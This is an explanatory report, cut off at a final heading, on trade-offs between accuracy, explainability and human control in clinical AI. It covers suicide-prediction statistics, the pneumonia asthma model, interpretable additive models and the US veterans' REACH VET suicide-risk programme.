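# Accuracy, explainability and human control in clinical AI: design trade-offs in mental health care

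## What performance, explainability and human control mean, and when they conflict

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that helps to diagnose patients, predict what will happen to them, choose their treatment or talk with them. Some of it follows rules that experts wrote, but most now relies on patterns learned from data. In mental health care, it includes models that estimate a person's risk of suicide, programs that suggest an antidepressant, and chatbots that take users through psychotherapy exercises.

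Designers, clinicians and regulators commonly want clinical AI to perform well, to be understandable and to stay under human control. These goals can conflict. The most accurate model may be too complex for anyone to follow, and a clinician who checks every output will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. How serious the conflict is depends a good deal on which kind of performance, explainability or control someone means, since each term covers several things.

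### Performance

Performance can mean how often a system's outputs are right, or how much its use improves patients' outcomes. A model could identify every depressed patient in a clinic without helping any of them, if no therapist is free to see them. Researchers mostly measure the outputs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of people and AI working together. Of the 26 that dealt with treatment decisions, only four measured what happened to patients in real care, such as asthma attacks or deaths from sepsis.

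No single measure captures how correct a model's outputs are. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. Most models produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a person is flagged. A lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms. The AUC (area under the curve) measures only how well the model ranks people, so it doesn't require a threshold. It is the chance that a random true case scores higher than a random non-case, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

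A clinician with a flagged patient in the room needs a different number, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who turn out to be true cases. It depends on how common the condition is in the group (its prevalence):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose 10,000 people take a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1% of them (100 people) have the condition. The test flags 80 of those 100. It also flags 10% of the other 9,900, which is 990 people. Only 80 of the 1,070 people flagged have the condition, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is 7.5%. If 20% of the group had the condition, the same test would have a PPV of 67%.

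Suicide prediction has a low positive predictive value (PPV) because suicide is rare. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled results from 53 studies in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, sensitivity for suicide was 45% and specificity was 95%. With a yearly prevalence of 0.7%, this gives a PPV of 6%. Of every 100 people flagged, 94 would not die by suicide, and the model would miss more than half of those who did. For self-harm, the pooled AUC was a respectable 0.80 but the PPV was 17%, so quoting only the AUC can make a model sound far more clinically useful than it is. The reviewers judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

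### Explainability

Transparency means disclosing that AI is in use, what data it learned from, how its makers tested it, and how it works. Explainability is the degree to which a person can learn why a system gave a particular output. A company could be fully transparent and still leave a patient unable to find out why its software put her on a high-risk list.

One way to achieve explainability is to use an interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to read its whole reasoning directly. An example is a score that adds two points for a past suicide attempt and one for a recent discharge from hospital. The alternative is to add a post-hoc explanation to a black box, a model too complex for a person to follow from input to output. A second method produces this explanation after the black box has given its output, and the explanation may misdescribe the model. *AI and the need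 for justification (to the patient)* gives the example of LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple equation to imitate the black box for one patient and similar cases. The terms that weigh most in the equation are then presented as the reasons for that patient's result.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks high-stakes decisions should not rely on explanations added to black box models. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she points out that an explanation which matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary. Any real explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a user who knows that it agrees with the model 90% of the time cannot tell whether the present case belongs to the other 10%. Even an explanation that matches the model's outputs can give the wrong reasons for them. Her example is a model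 that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the American data, so a second model could reproduce many of the predictions from race. A defendant given that explanation would conclude that race was the reason, although the original model never used it.

Researchers disagree about whether interpretable models have to be less accurate. Rudin calls this trade-off a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful variables, where she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally. She adds that analysts who can interpret a model find mistakes in their data and so end up with a better model. Some studies do find a difference. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an interpretable model, which means the black box would correctly rank about 17 more of every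 1,000 random pairs of a case and a non-case. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025), a black box also predicted hospital falls better than an interpretable model, but the interpretable model was still substantially better than the tool staff already had. Neither result shows how large the difference would be for psychiatric data. Holm (2024), in *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health*, treats the trade-off as an ethical choice that developers make, perhaps without noticing, when they pick a type of algorithm to predict depression.

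Explanations also affect the people who read them, sometimes for the worse. Among 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty, Strong and colleagues counted 38 that reported better understanding or diagnostic accuracy and 22 in which certain formats added mental effort or led users to rely on the AI too much, with some studies in both groups. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which deliberately biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. An experiment with antidepressant advice also found that explanations can fail to correct errors.

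The hope that explanations would persuade doctors to accept AI dates from the 1970s, when researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that used if-then rules to identify the bacteria behind severe infections and recommend antibiotics. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by its builders, traces MYCIN's explanations to a debugging command that displayed the current rule in programming code. The team realised that the same rule in English would show a physician why the program was asking a question. They later added WHY and HOW commands, which let the user move up and down the chain of reasoning. By then, a main purpose of the explanations was to gain acceptance. Scott, Clancey, Davis and Shortliffe argued that experts would more readily accept a program that could explain its actions, and when the group surveyed 200 physicians, high-quality explanation was the most important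 requirement. Yet no clinic ever used MYCIN routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives practical reasons for this. Most physicians were content with how they already chose antibiotics, and a consultation could take up to an hour, since they had to find a terminal, type in laboratory results that other computers already held, and wait.

### Human control

Human control is the power of a clinician, patient or operator to approve, change, stop or refuse what a system does. A clinician's control usually covers one decision about one patient. A patient's control depends first on knowing that the software is in use. A member of the public in the study *Cautious optimism* wanted "to be able to opt in or opt out at any time". The operator, which is the hospital or company that runs the system, can retrain the model, change the threshold or switch the system off.

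One party can have a great deal of control while another has none. A hospital might let its psychiatrists veto any output but never tell patients that software was involved. The parties also see different information. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers monitor results in bulk and repair the model, and from compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. A psychiatrist who reads one risk score at a time is unlikely to notice that the model has become less accurate for older men, but someone who reads a year of results might.

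Chatbot operators can exercise control before a conversation starts by using a scripted chatbot, in which people have written or approved every reply. In a generative chatbot, a large language model (a model trained on very large amounts of text to produce language) composes the replies during the conversation, and usually nobody reads them before the user does. The operator therefore relies more on escalation, which means passing a case from the software to a person or service, such as a clinician, reviewer, relative or emergency service.

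The table below sets out four degrees of human control over individual decisions. Its last column gives the nearest match in a scheme that the American Medical Association adopted so that billing codes could describe the work of machines. *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022) explains the scheme's three categories: assistive software detects something, augmentative software analyses or quantifies it, and autonomous software draws the clinical conclusion.

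| Degree | The software | A person | Nearest billing category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | informs, for example by showing a risk score | interprets the information and decides | assistive or augmentative |
| 2 | recommends an action | approves it before anything happens | autonomous, level I |
| 3 | acts | watches and can stop it | autonomous, level II |
| 4 | acts | checks a sample of cases later | autonomous, level III |

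Degrees 1 and 2 are decision support, meaning the software advises a clinician, who makes the decision. The billing scheme still calls degree 2 "autonomous" because the software reaches its conclusion by itself, so a product's label doesn't reliably show who makes the final decision. Degree 4 matches level III only loosely. At level III, the physician has to take the initiative to contest what the device does, and the definition doesn't require anyone to check. An operator or regulator has to add a duty to check a sample.

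A person can also have a veto but be unable to use it. Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer must understand enough to recognise when to step in and have the power to do so, and that poor design can make people responsible for harm they could not have prevented. Explainability can support control here, because a clinician who doesn't know why a program recommends a drug has little basis for refusing it.

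### What human review does to the error rate

It is tempting to assume that a human check can only help. A simple model shows why that is false. Let the AI err at rate e. Reviewers look at every output, catch a share d of the errors, and wrongly overturn a share h of the correct outputs. Two kinds of error remain at the end, those that the reviewers missed and those that they introduced:

final error rate = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)h

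Suppose reviewers catch half of the AI's errors (d = 50%) and spoil one in fifty of its correct outputs (h = 2%). If the AI errs 5% of the time, 2.5 percentage points of error remain after review and the reviewers add 1.9, so the error rate falls slightly, to 4.4%. If the AI errs only 2% of the time, 1 point remains and the reviewers add almost 2, so the error rate rises to about 3%. The break-even AI error rate is e = h/(d + h), here about 3.8%. Below that rate, the same careful reviewers introduce more errors than they correct because there are so many correct outputs to spoil.

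The model assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that all errors are equally bad, that a reviewer who catches an error replaces it with the right answer, and that d and h stay the same whatever the AI's error rate. None of these assumptions is quite true. Reviewers may well become less watchful as errors become rarer, which would lower d. Some errors also do more harm than others, so a service might accept more errors overall if the extra ones are unnecessary phone calls and the ones it avoids are missed suicides.

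Estimates of d are discouraging. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study in which physicians checked AI drafts of replies to patients' messages and missed, on average, two thirds of the faulty ones. With d at one third and h still at 2%, review would raise a 5% error rate to 5.2%. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should overrule it. But doctors would have made some of the same errors without the AI. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, gave 13 Spanish family doctors difficult simulated patients. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 56% of consultations if the suggestion was on the screen, and in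 39% if the doctor never saw it. Automation bias might explain the difference, which was not statistically significant.

Estimates of h can be far above 2%. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of an oesophageal disease, examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of all cases. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians who rejected the AI's diagnosis were right in only 33 of 104 cases. The same clinicians still benefited greatly from the software overall. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 of their own initial errors and changed 46 correct diagnoses to incorrect ones. A clinician using AI can therefore do better than an unaided clinician without doing better than the AI alone, so reports that "AI plus doctor" did better need to specify the comparison. Doctors can also fail to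 benefit from good advice without rejecting it outright. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes an AI that outperformed 78% of 227 radiologists by AUC but did not improve their average accuracy when they used it, because they gave its output too little weight.

Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, find it ironic that developers build many of these systems to outperform human experts, and the same experts then oversee them. Oversight can still be worthwhile, because reviewers may notice things the software has no data on, and somebody has to answer for the decision. But the irony is a reason to measure how much a human check helps at the software's actual error rate.

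### Why mental health care is harder

Most of these measurements come from images and infections, where a biopsy or a culture can eventually show who was right. Psychiatry rarely has such a test. As Holm notes, no blood test settles whether someone has depression. Diagnosis rests on interviews and questionnaires, patients vary in what they are willing to reveal, and general practitioners fail to make the correct diagnosis in about half of cases. A model trained on such diagnoses learns clinicians' judgements, so its "accuracy" largely measures agreement with them. When a reviewer and the model disagree, it may be impossible to tell which is wrong, which makes e, d and h all uncertain.

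The worst outcomes are also rare, even among people at high risk. Spittal and colleagues estimated the suicide rate in the year after discharge from a psychiatric ward at about 0.5%. A clinician who reviewed the risk scores of 200 such patients a year would see roughly one death, which is far too little feedback to learn when to trust the score.

Finally, the law in many countries allows mental health clinicians to detain people and treat them against their will. The patient's own control, the power to refuse, is then weakest when the decision is most serious. In most of medicine a false alarm leads to another test, but in mental health care it could contribute to someone's detention, and a missed case could end in a death. A person who wants to challenge a detention needs to know the grounds for it, and a post-hoc explanation that misdescribes the model would give them the wrong grounds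 to contest.

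## The pneumonia risk model and the dispute over black boxes in medicine

A pneumonia study comes up repeatedly in arguments about black boxes in medicine. The outcome that matters most in pneumonia, death, is far easier to verify than a psychiatric diagnosis. In the mid-1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. A hospital stay cost about $7,500 and home treatment at most about $420, and hospitals are risky for people with weak immune systems. The researchers planned to train a model to predict each patient's chance of dying, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and send the others home with antibiotics.

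Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults at 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients died. The models included a neural network, which is a black box with roughly 600 adjustable weights, and logistic regression, which gives each variable a weight and adds up the results. The team also tested a program that learns if-then rules. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, give the example of a rule that a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below 60 is at high risk.

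From one of the project's datasets, the program also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, although doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Richard Caruana, a computer scientist who had worked on the project, described this rule two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015).

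The rule was nevertheless an accurate summary of the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died. But the project wanted a model that would help decide whom to admit. A model with this rule would favour sending asthma patients home, away from the care that had kept them alive. The records and the decision involved two different probabilities:

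What the model learned: P(death | patient's features, usual care)

What the decision required: P(death | patient's features, treatment at home)

Cooper and colleagues had data only on hospital patients, so they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They stated this assumption openly and explained that ideal data would probably never exist, because a trial that randomly assigned patients to hospital or home would leave some very sick people at home. The assumption may have been reasonable for most patients, but the team found that it was badly wrong for those with asthma when they read a rule that a model had learned from the data.

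The neural network had learned from the same kind of records, so the team assumed it had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to repair this, such as retraining the network without asthma patients, but they couldn't check it for similar patterns. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a hypothetical example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody would have known. The team therefore rejected the network and chose logistic regression. That model had learned the same asthma pattern, but as a single visible weight, which they could change from negative to positive.

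How much accuracy they gave up is less clear than the story suggests. Caruana and colleagues cite AUCs of 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression on a second, smaller dataset. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) gives the details. It used data on 2,287 patients to predict death, severe complications or emergency admission to intensive care. Its logistic regression scored 0.829 after training on 800 patients but only 0.774 after training on 1,601, perhaps because of how it selected variables. The rule learner, whose rules people could read, scored 0.851 against the network's 0.863, a difference that was not statistically significant. On the larger dataset, the eight models hardly differed. Among the 30% of patients each model rated safest, less than 1.5% died. Most of the well-known gap therefore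 seems to come from one poorly performing logistic regression.

### A model made of curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a type of model that they hoped would be as accurate as a black box and as easy to correct as logistic regression. It is a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA2M:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the patient's probability of death and β₀ is a baseline, the same for every patient. Each xⱼ is the value of one variable, such as age, and fⱼ is a curve that turns this value into points to add or subtract. The terms fᵢⱼ do the same for pairs of variables, and a clinician can view them as heat maps. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pair terms. Unlike a straight line, a curve can show that very slow and very fast heartbeats are both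 dangerous.

The method learns the shape of each curve from the data by combining many small decision trees. It repeats this process on 100 random resamples of the patients and averages the results. It then searches for pairs of variables that account for the errors left by the single-variable curves. The pneumonia model includes 46 single variables and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, for a total of 56 terms.

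The model predicts risk by adding up the points and converting the total to a probability. A baseline risk of 10% corresponds to a total of about −2.2. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, which raises the risk to about 14% if every other term is zero. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one more point, which raises the risk to about 30% or more.

A clinician can check each term against medical knowledge. The age curve is flat until 50 and climbs steeply between 66 and 90, as expected. The asthma term is negative, so having asthma lowers a patient's predicted risk. The clinician can delete this term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Every term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the overall predictions, and the other terms stay the same.

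The graphs also revealed problems that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, possibly because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve had a strange shape, and the dataset turned out to contain no heart rates between 40 and 120 because normal values had been entered as zero.

The table gives AUCs for the pneumonia data and for a much larger problem, predicting which of about 100,000 hospital patients would return within 30 days of discharge. Random forests and LogitBoost are black boxes that combine many decision trees.

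| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs (GA2M) | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs had the highest AUC for pneumonia and nearly tied with LogitBoost for readmission. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, adds that the additive model matched the best neural networks from the 1990s on the pneumonia data. Logistic regression did noticeably worse on readmission, so the choice of interpretable model can matter more than the choice between an interpretable model and a black box.

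The repair has limits. Deleting the asthma term makes the model treat asthma as having no effect on risk, which is also false. Redrawing it requires an estimate of how dangerous asthma is for patients at home, which data on hospital patients cannot provide, so the corrected value has to come from an expert's judgment. Retraining the model without the asthma variable might not help either. Caruana and colleagues note that the remaining curves would shift where their variables correlate with the missing one. Wheezing, for example, is correlated with asthma and was also one of the model's variables.

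Larger models are also harder to inspect. A diligent clinician could study 56 graphs, but the readmission model has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues therefore rank the terms for each patient, and they show the top six for three patients. The ranking accurately shows the largest contributions to one prediction, but it is a much weaker safeguard against hidden errors, because a harmful term that lowers a patient's predicted risk would not appear among those that raise it most.

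### The accuracy cost of interpretable models

These results fit Rudin's view that interpretable models are often as accurate as black boxes on tabular data. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the larger improvements came from interpreting the results and correcting the data. She also compares COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to predict reoffending, with a model of three if-then rules that use only age, sex and prior offences. The two are about equally accurate on data from one Florida county, although COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs.

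Rudin's method for finding such rules puts an explicit price on complexity. It searches for the model that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ set at 0.01, the model gains another rule only if that rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best set of rules is computationally hard, and she concedes that interpretable models often take more work and expertise to build, but she considers the work worthwhile for high-stakes decisions. She suggests a law that would bar black boxes from certain uses whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers of black boxes to report how well interpretable models do on the same task.

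One reply is that small differences in accuracy add up over millions of patients, as Cooper and colleagues argued in 2005 using their neural network. If doctors had followed its recommendations at one threshold, they would have sent home 394 of 686 test patients, five of whom (1.3%) had a dire outcome. They actually sent home 280, five of whom (1.8%) had a dire outcome. If the same change applied to all American emergency patients with pneumonia, there would be roughly 200,000 fewer admissions a year, saving nearly $1.5 billion at the costs the study cites.

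The figures are less persuasive than they look because they compare the network with doctors' usual practice, not with an interpretable model that scored 0.851. They also depend on the assumption that failed for asthma, that patients who did well in hospital would have done well at home. Doctors had sent only 280 patients home, so at least 114 of the 394 had been in hospital, and their good outcomes may have depended on being there. Still, if a black box is more accurate, a hospital that rejects it will make more errors. Rudin's mandate would not stop the hospital from using it.

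Both recent comparisons in the previous section favoured the black box, in one case by less than 0.02 in AUC. A gap this small could come from the type of model or from how much effort the researchers put into each one. For suicide prediction, the comparison between simple and complex models matters for a programme already in use.

Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, although she thinks designers can build some kinds of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Additive models are poorly suited to raw images because they work when each variable means something by itself. A doctor can learn from a curve showing how risk depends on age, but not from one showing how it depends on the brightness of a single pixel in a scan. The same problem arises with the sound wave of a patient's voice and, to a lesser extent, with the words in clinical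 notes. A designer can first convert these data into meaningful variables, as Caruana and colleagues did when they used summaries of doctors' notes in the readmission model. But the conversion may lose information, and if a neural network performs it, part of the system is still a black box.

Whether explainability reduces accuracy can depend on the method used, and reviews of medical imaging can obscure this. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026), 18.8% of studies used some method of explanation. Their models outlined tumours slightly better than the others, with an overlap score of 0.916 against 0.891, but the difference was well within chance. Most of these studies used heat maps made after the fact, which leave the underlying network unchanged. There was therefore no reason to expect a loss of accuracy, and the comparison cannot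 show what an interpretable network would have scored.

### Whether tested accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London questions whether doctors need to understand how their tools work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still don't know for certain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. London adds that experienced clinicians often can't fully explain their own judgements. He concludes that careful testing should decide which tools medicine uses. He calls a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the errors.

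London reads the asthma case differently from Caruana. In his view, the model correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and the mistake was using those predictions to decide who needs care. His remedy is to define the task, test the model on exactly that task and forbid other uses. He also worries about readable models, because people who can see an association tend to treat it as a cause.

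*The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against the charge of lethal prejudice. The pneumonia case suggests one defence, that an ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the error. Cooper and colleagues tested their models on patients from the same hospitals, where those with asthma had also received intensive care, so rating these patients as low-risk would have improved a model's score. Data from another hospital would have given the same result if that hospital treated asthma the same way.

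A trial of the model in use could have revealed the problem. London calls for such trials, and Cooper and colleagues proposed one in 1997 in which only some clinicians would have the model's advice. But a trial would have detected the error only after doctors had sent asthma patients home, and a good average result could have hidden harm to a small group. Reading the rule took a few seconds and put nobody at risk. In a set of lecture slides, Caruana (2017) argues that even a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, is not safe to use until an expert can understand and edit it.

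That goes too far in the other direction, because inspecting a model catches only the errors that look wrong. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted something every doctor knows. A false pattern that agreed with medical opinion would probably have gone unnoticed, much as doctors accepted the theory behind radical mastectomy for years. London's case for testing is strongest where experts know least about causes, and a clinic that can both inspect and test a model has no good reason to do only one.

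### Explanations added to a black box

Many developers hope to avoid the choice by keeping the black box and adding a post-hoc explanation. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are not reliable enough to support decisions about individual patients. They see rigorous testing on the developers' own data and on outside data as a more direct way to get what people want from explanations, and they caution against requiring explainability for clinical use.

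Studies of heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image or recording that most influenced a model, support their doubts. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* found that all seven methods it tested were significantly worse than human experts at locating disease. The gap between the best method and the experts was largest when the abnormality was small or had a complex shape. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, physicians who studied heat maps from a network that inferred a patient's sex from a heart tracing could not name any feature to which the network consistently reacted. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* warns that a little noise in a heart tracing can move the highlighted area without changing the prediction.

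A heat map that misses the disease is hard to interpret, though, because the map may be inaccurate or the network may have relied on something else in the image. Even an accurate map shows only which parts of the image the network used. In Rudin's example, an image classifier produced nearly identical heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" from the same photograph of a dog. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works.

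None of this counts against the additive pneumonia model, because its curves are the model itself and so cannot misrepresent it. Rudin and Ghassemi's group both distrust post-hoc explanations, but Rudin would replace the black box, while Ghassemi's group would test it. Where no interpretable model is accurate enough, only testing is possible, and it can still miss errors like the one in the asthma case.

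*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning but argues that they can still help clinicians understand a system, justify their decisions and make fewer errors when using it. The studies of clinicians in the previous section gave only mixed support to the claim about errors.

The case for giving explanations to developers is stronger than the case for giving them to doctors. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine rather than the patient's condition. She says that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this. A developer who looks through a thousand heat maps can spot a recurring fault even if some of the maps are wrong, but a doctor with one patient's map can't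 tell whether it is wrong.

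## The US veterans' suicide-risk programme: from a short formula to a complex model

Since 2017, the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the health service of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), has used a suicide-risk model to help select patients for extra attention. The programme is called REACH VET (Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment). Its model was a formula with 61 variables until June 2025, when the VHA replaced it with a far more complex one. Every month the software scores more than six million patients and flags the 0.1% with the highest scores at each medical centre. It has flagged more than 130,000 veterans so far, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025).

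Asking patients whether they are suicidal misses most of those who later die by suicide. McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a set of slides from the VA's suicide prevention office, reports that 72% of suicides occurred among patients who had screened negative on a standard question about suicidal thoughts. In the army, 95% of suicide attempts came from soldiers who had denied being suicidal at a routine health assessment, according to *Predicting suicide attempts among US Army soldiers using information available* (2025). Medical records depend less on what a patient will admit, and in 2013 VHA began work on a model that would use them.

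### From 381 variables to 61

For the proof of concept, VHA's researchers used the records of every patient who died by suicide between 2009 and 2011 and of a 1% sample of patients who were still alive. They fitted a logistic regression with 381 variables to one part of the data and tested it on the rest. The 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk died by suicide at about 30 times the average rate.

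A model of that size was awkward to run every month. It also risked overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in the training data that don't recur in new patients. Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who helped VHA shrink the model, explains in Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) that accuracy rises as variables are added, then levels off and starts to fall.

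The remedy was penalised regression. Ordinary logistic regression chooses whatever weights fit the training records best, so nearly every variable gets some weight, even if its link to suicide is a coincidence. Penalised regression charges for weight. It looks for the weights βⱼ that minimise

(misfit to the training records) + λ × [α Σ|βⱼ| + (1 − α) Σβⱼ²]

Here λ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the mix of its two parts. The first part rises at a constant rate as a weight moves away from zero, so a variable that barely improves the fit gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out. The second part is tiny for small weights but grows quickly for large ones, which keeps weights moderate and spreads them across variables that overlap, such as two prescriptions that doctors often give together. The first part alone gives the lasso, and the mixture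 gives the elastic net. Kessler refers to the VHA model as a lasso, while McCarthy describes an elastic net. In both methods, λ plays the same role as Rudin's penalty for each extra rule.

*Developing practical suicide risk prediction model targeting high risk patients* (Kessler, Hwang and colleagues, 2017) used the records of 6,360 patients who had died by suicide and about 2.1 million comparison records. A penalised regression with 61 variables identified about as many of the deaths as the 381-variable version. Several common machine-learning methods also gave similar results. With the best of these, which adds up many small decision trees, 10.7% of suicides were among the 1% of patients with the highest predicted risk. VHA deployed the penalised regression.

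*Veteran Suicide* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists all the variables in the formula. Many are what a psychiatrist would expect, such as a suicide attempt in the past month, a recent discharge from a psychiatric ward, depression, homelessness, or being a divorced man. Others are harder to interpret, including arthritis, statin prescriptions, and the number of days of outpatient care in the single month 15 months earlier.

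A formula like this is harder to interpret than the pneumonia curves. Anyone with the weights can recompute a veteran's score, but no doctor has a prior opinion about how outpatient visits 15 months ago affect suicide risk, so a weight with the wrong sign would not stand out the way the asthma rule did. The penalty may also have removed a variable only because another one carried the same information. According to GAO, VHA warns against assuming that an excluded condition, such as bipolar II disorder, doesn't predict suicide.

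### How accurate the 2017 formula was

VHA's early studies mostly reported how concentrated the risk was in the highest-risk group. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, calculated the more usual measures. They applied the formula to everyone in VHA care at the start of each of five months in 2018, an average of 6.28 million patients per month, and counted outcomes over the next 30 days.

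| Monthly average | Deaths by suicide | Attempts or deaths |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 179 | 2,236 |
| The 6,276 flagged patients | 3.4 | 325 |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 0.054% | 5.2% |
| Share of cases outside the flagged group | 98.1% | 85.5% |

The patients the formula flagged died by suicide at about 19 times the rate of everyone else, so it does find people at unusual risk, but it missed 98 of every 100 suicides. According to slides from the Veterans Health Administration, sensitivity equals the flagged group's relative rate multiplied by the share of patients flagged. The formula flagged 0.1% of patients, so its sensitivity was about 19 × 0.1%, or 1.9%. For a list this short to include half of all suicides, the people on it would have to die by suicide at 500 times the average rate.

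The PPV for deaths is very low partly because the list is much longer than the number of deaths. An average of 179 patients died each month and the list has 6,276 places, so even a list that included all of them would have a PPV of only about 2.9%. The actual PPV of 0.054% is still poor compared with that maximum. The limit on PPV also doesn't explain the missed deaths, since the list has room for all 179 patients.

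The 30-day window lowers the figure further. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) found that 0.28% of patients died by suicide within six months of entering the flagged group, about five times the 30-day figure.

Harris and colleagues caution that their data come from a period when the programme was running, so outreach may have prevented some attempts and deaths among flagged patients, which would make the formula look worse than it was. They think this effect was minimal. They also had to reconstruct the 2018 scores because the originals were not available.

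Adding predictors did not clearly improve the model. Veterans who have recently been in jail, prison or court make up 0.8% of VHA patients and 11.8% of the flagged group, although the formula has no variable for legal trouble. Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025), in *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, refitted the weights to predict attempts or deaths. Among these legal-involved veterans, a model trained on all patients had a PPV of 11.7% and one trained only on this group had a PPV of 12.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding four predictors suggested by clinicians, including family discord and severe pain, gave 12.1%. All three figures are inflated because each model was tested on the same records used to train it. The original weights had a PPV of 6.8% for this group in 2018, so the choice of outcome to predict and the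 age of the weights may matter more than a few extra variables.

Kessler would score only recently hospitalised veterans. He told Government Executive that this would reach three times as many of those who die by suicide for the same money and effort. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* analysed 391,018 psychiatric admissions to VHA hospitals. The 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk accounted for 22% to 32% of later suicides, depending on the period, and 1.2% of that group died by suicide within a year.

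### The dispute over positive predictive value

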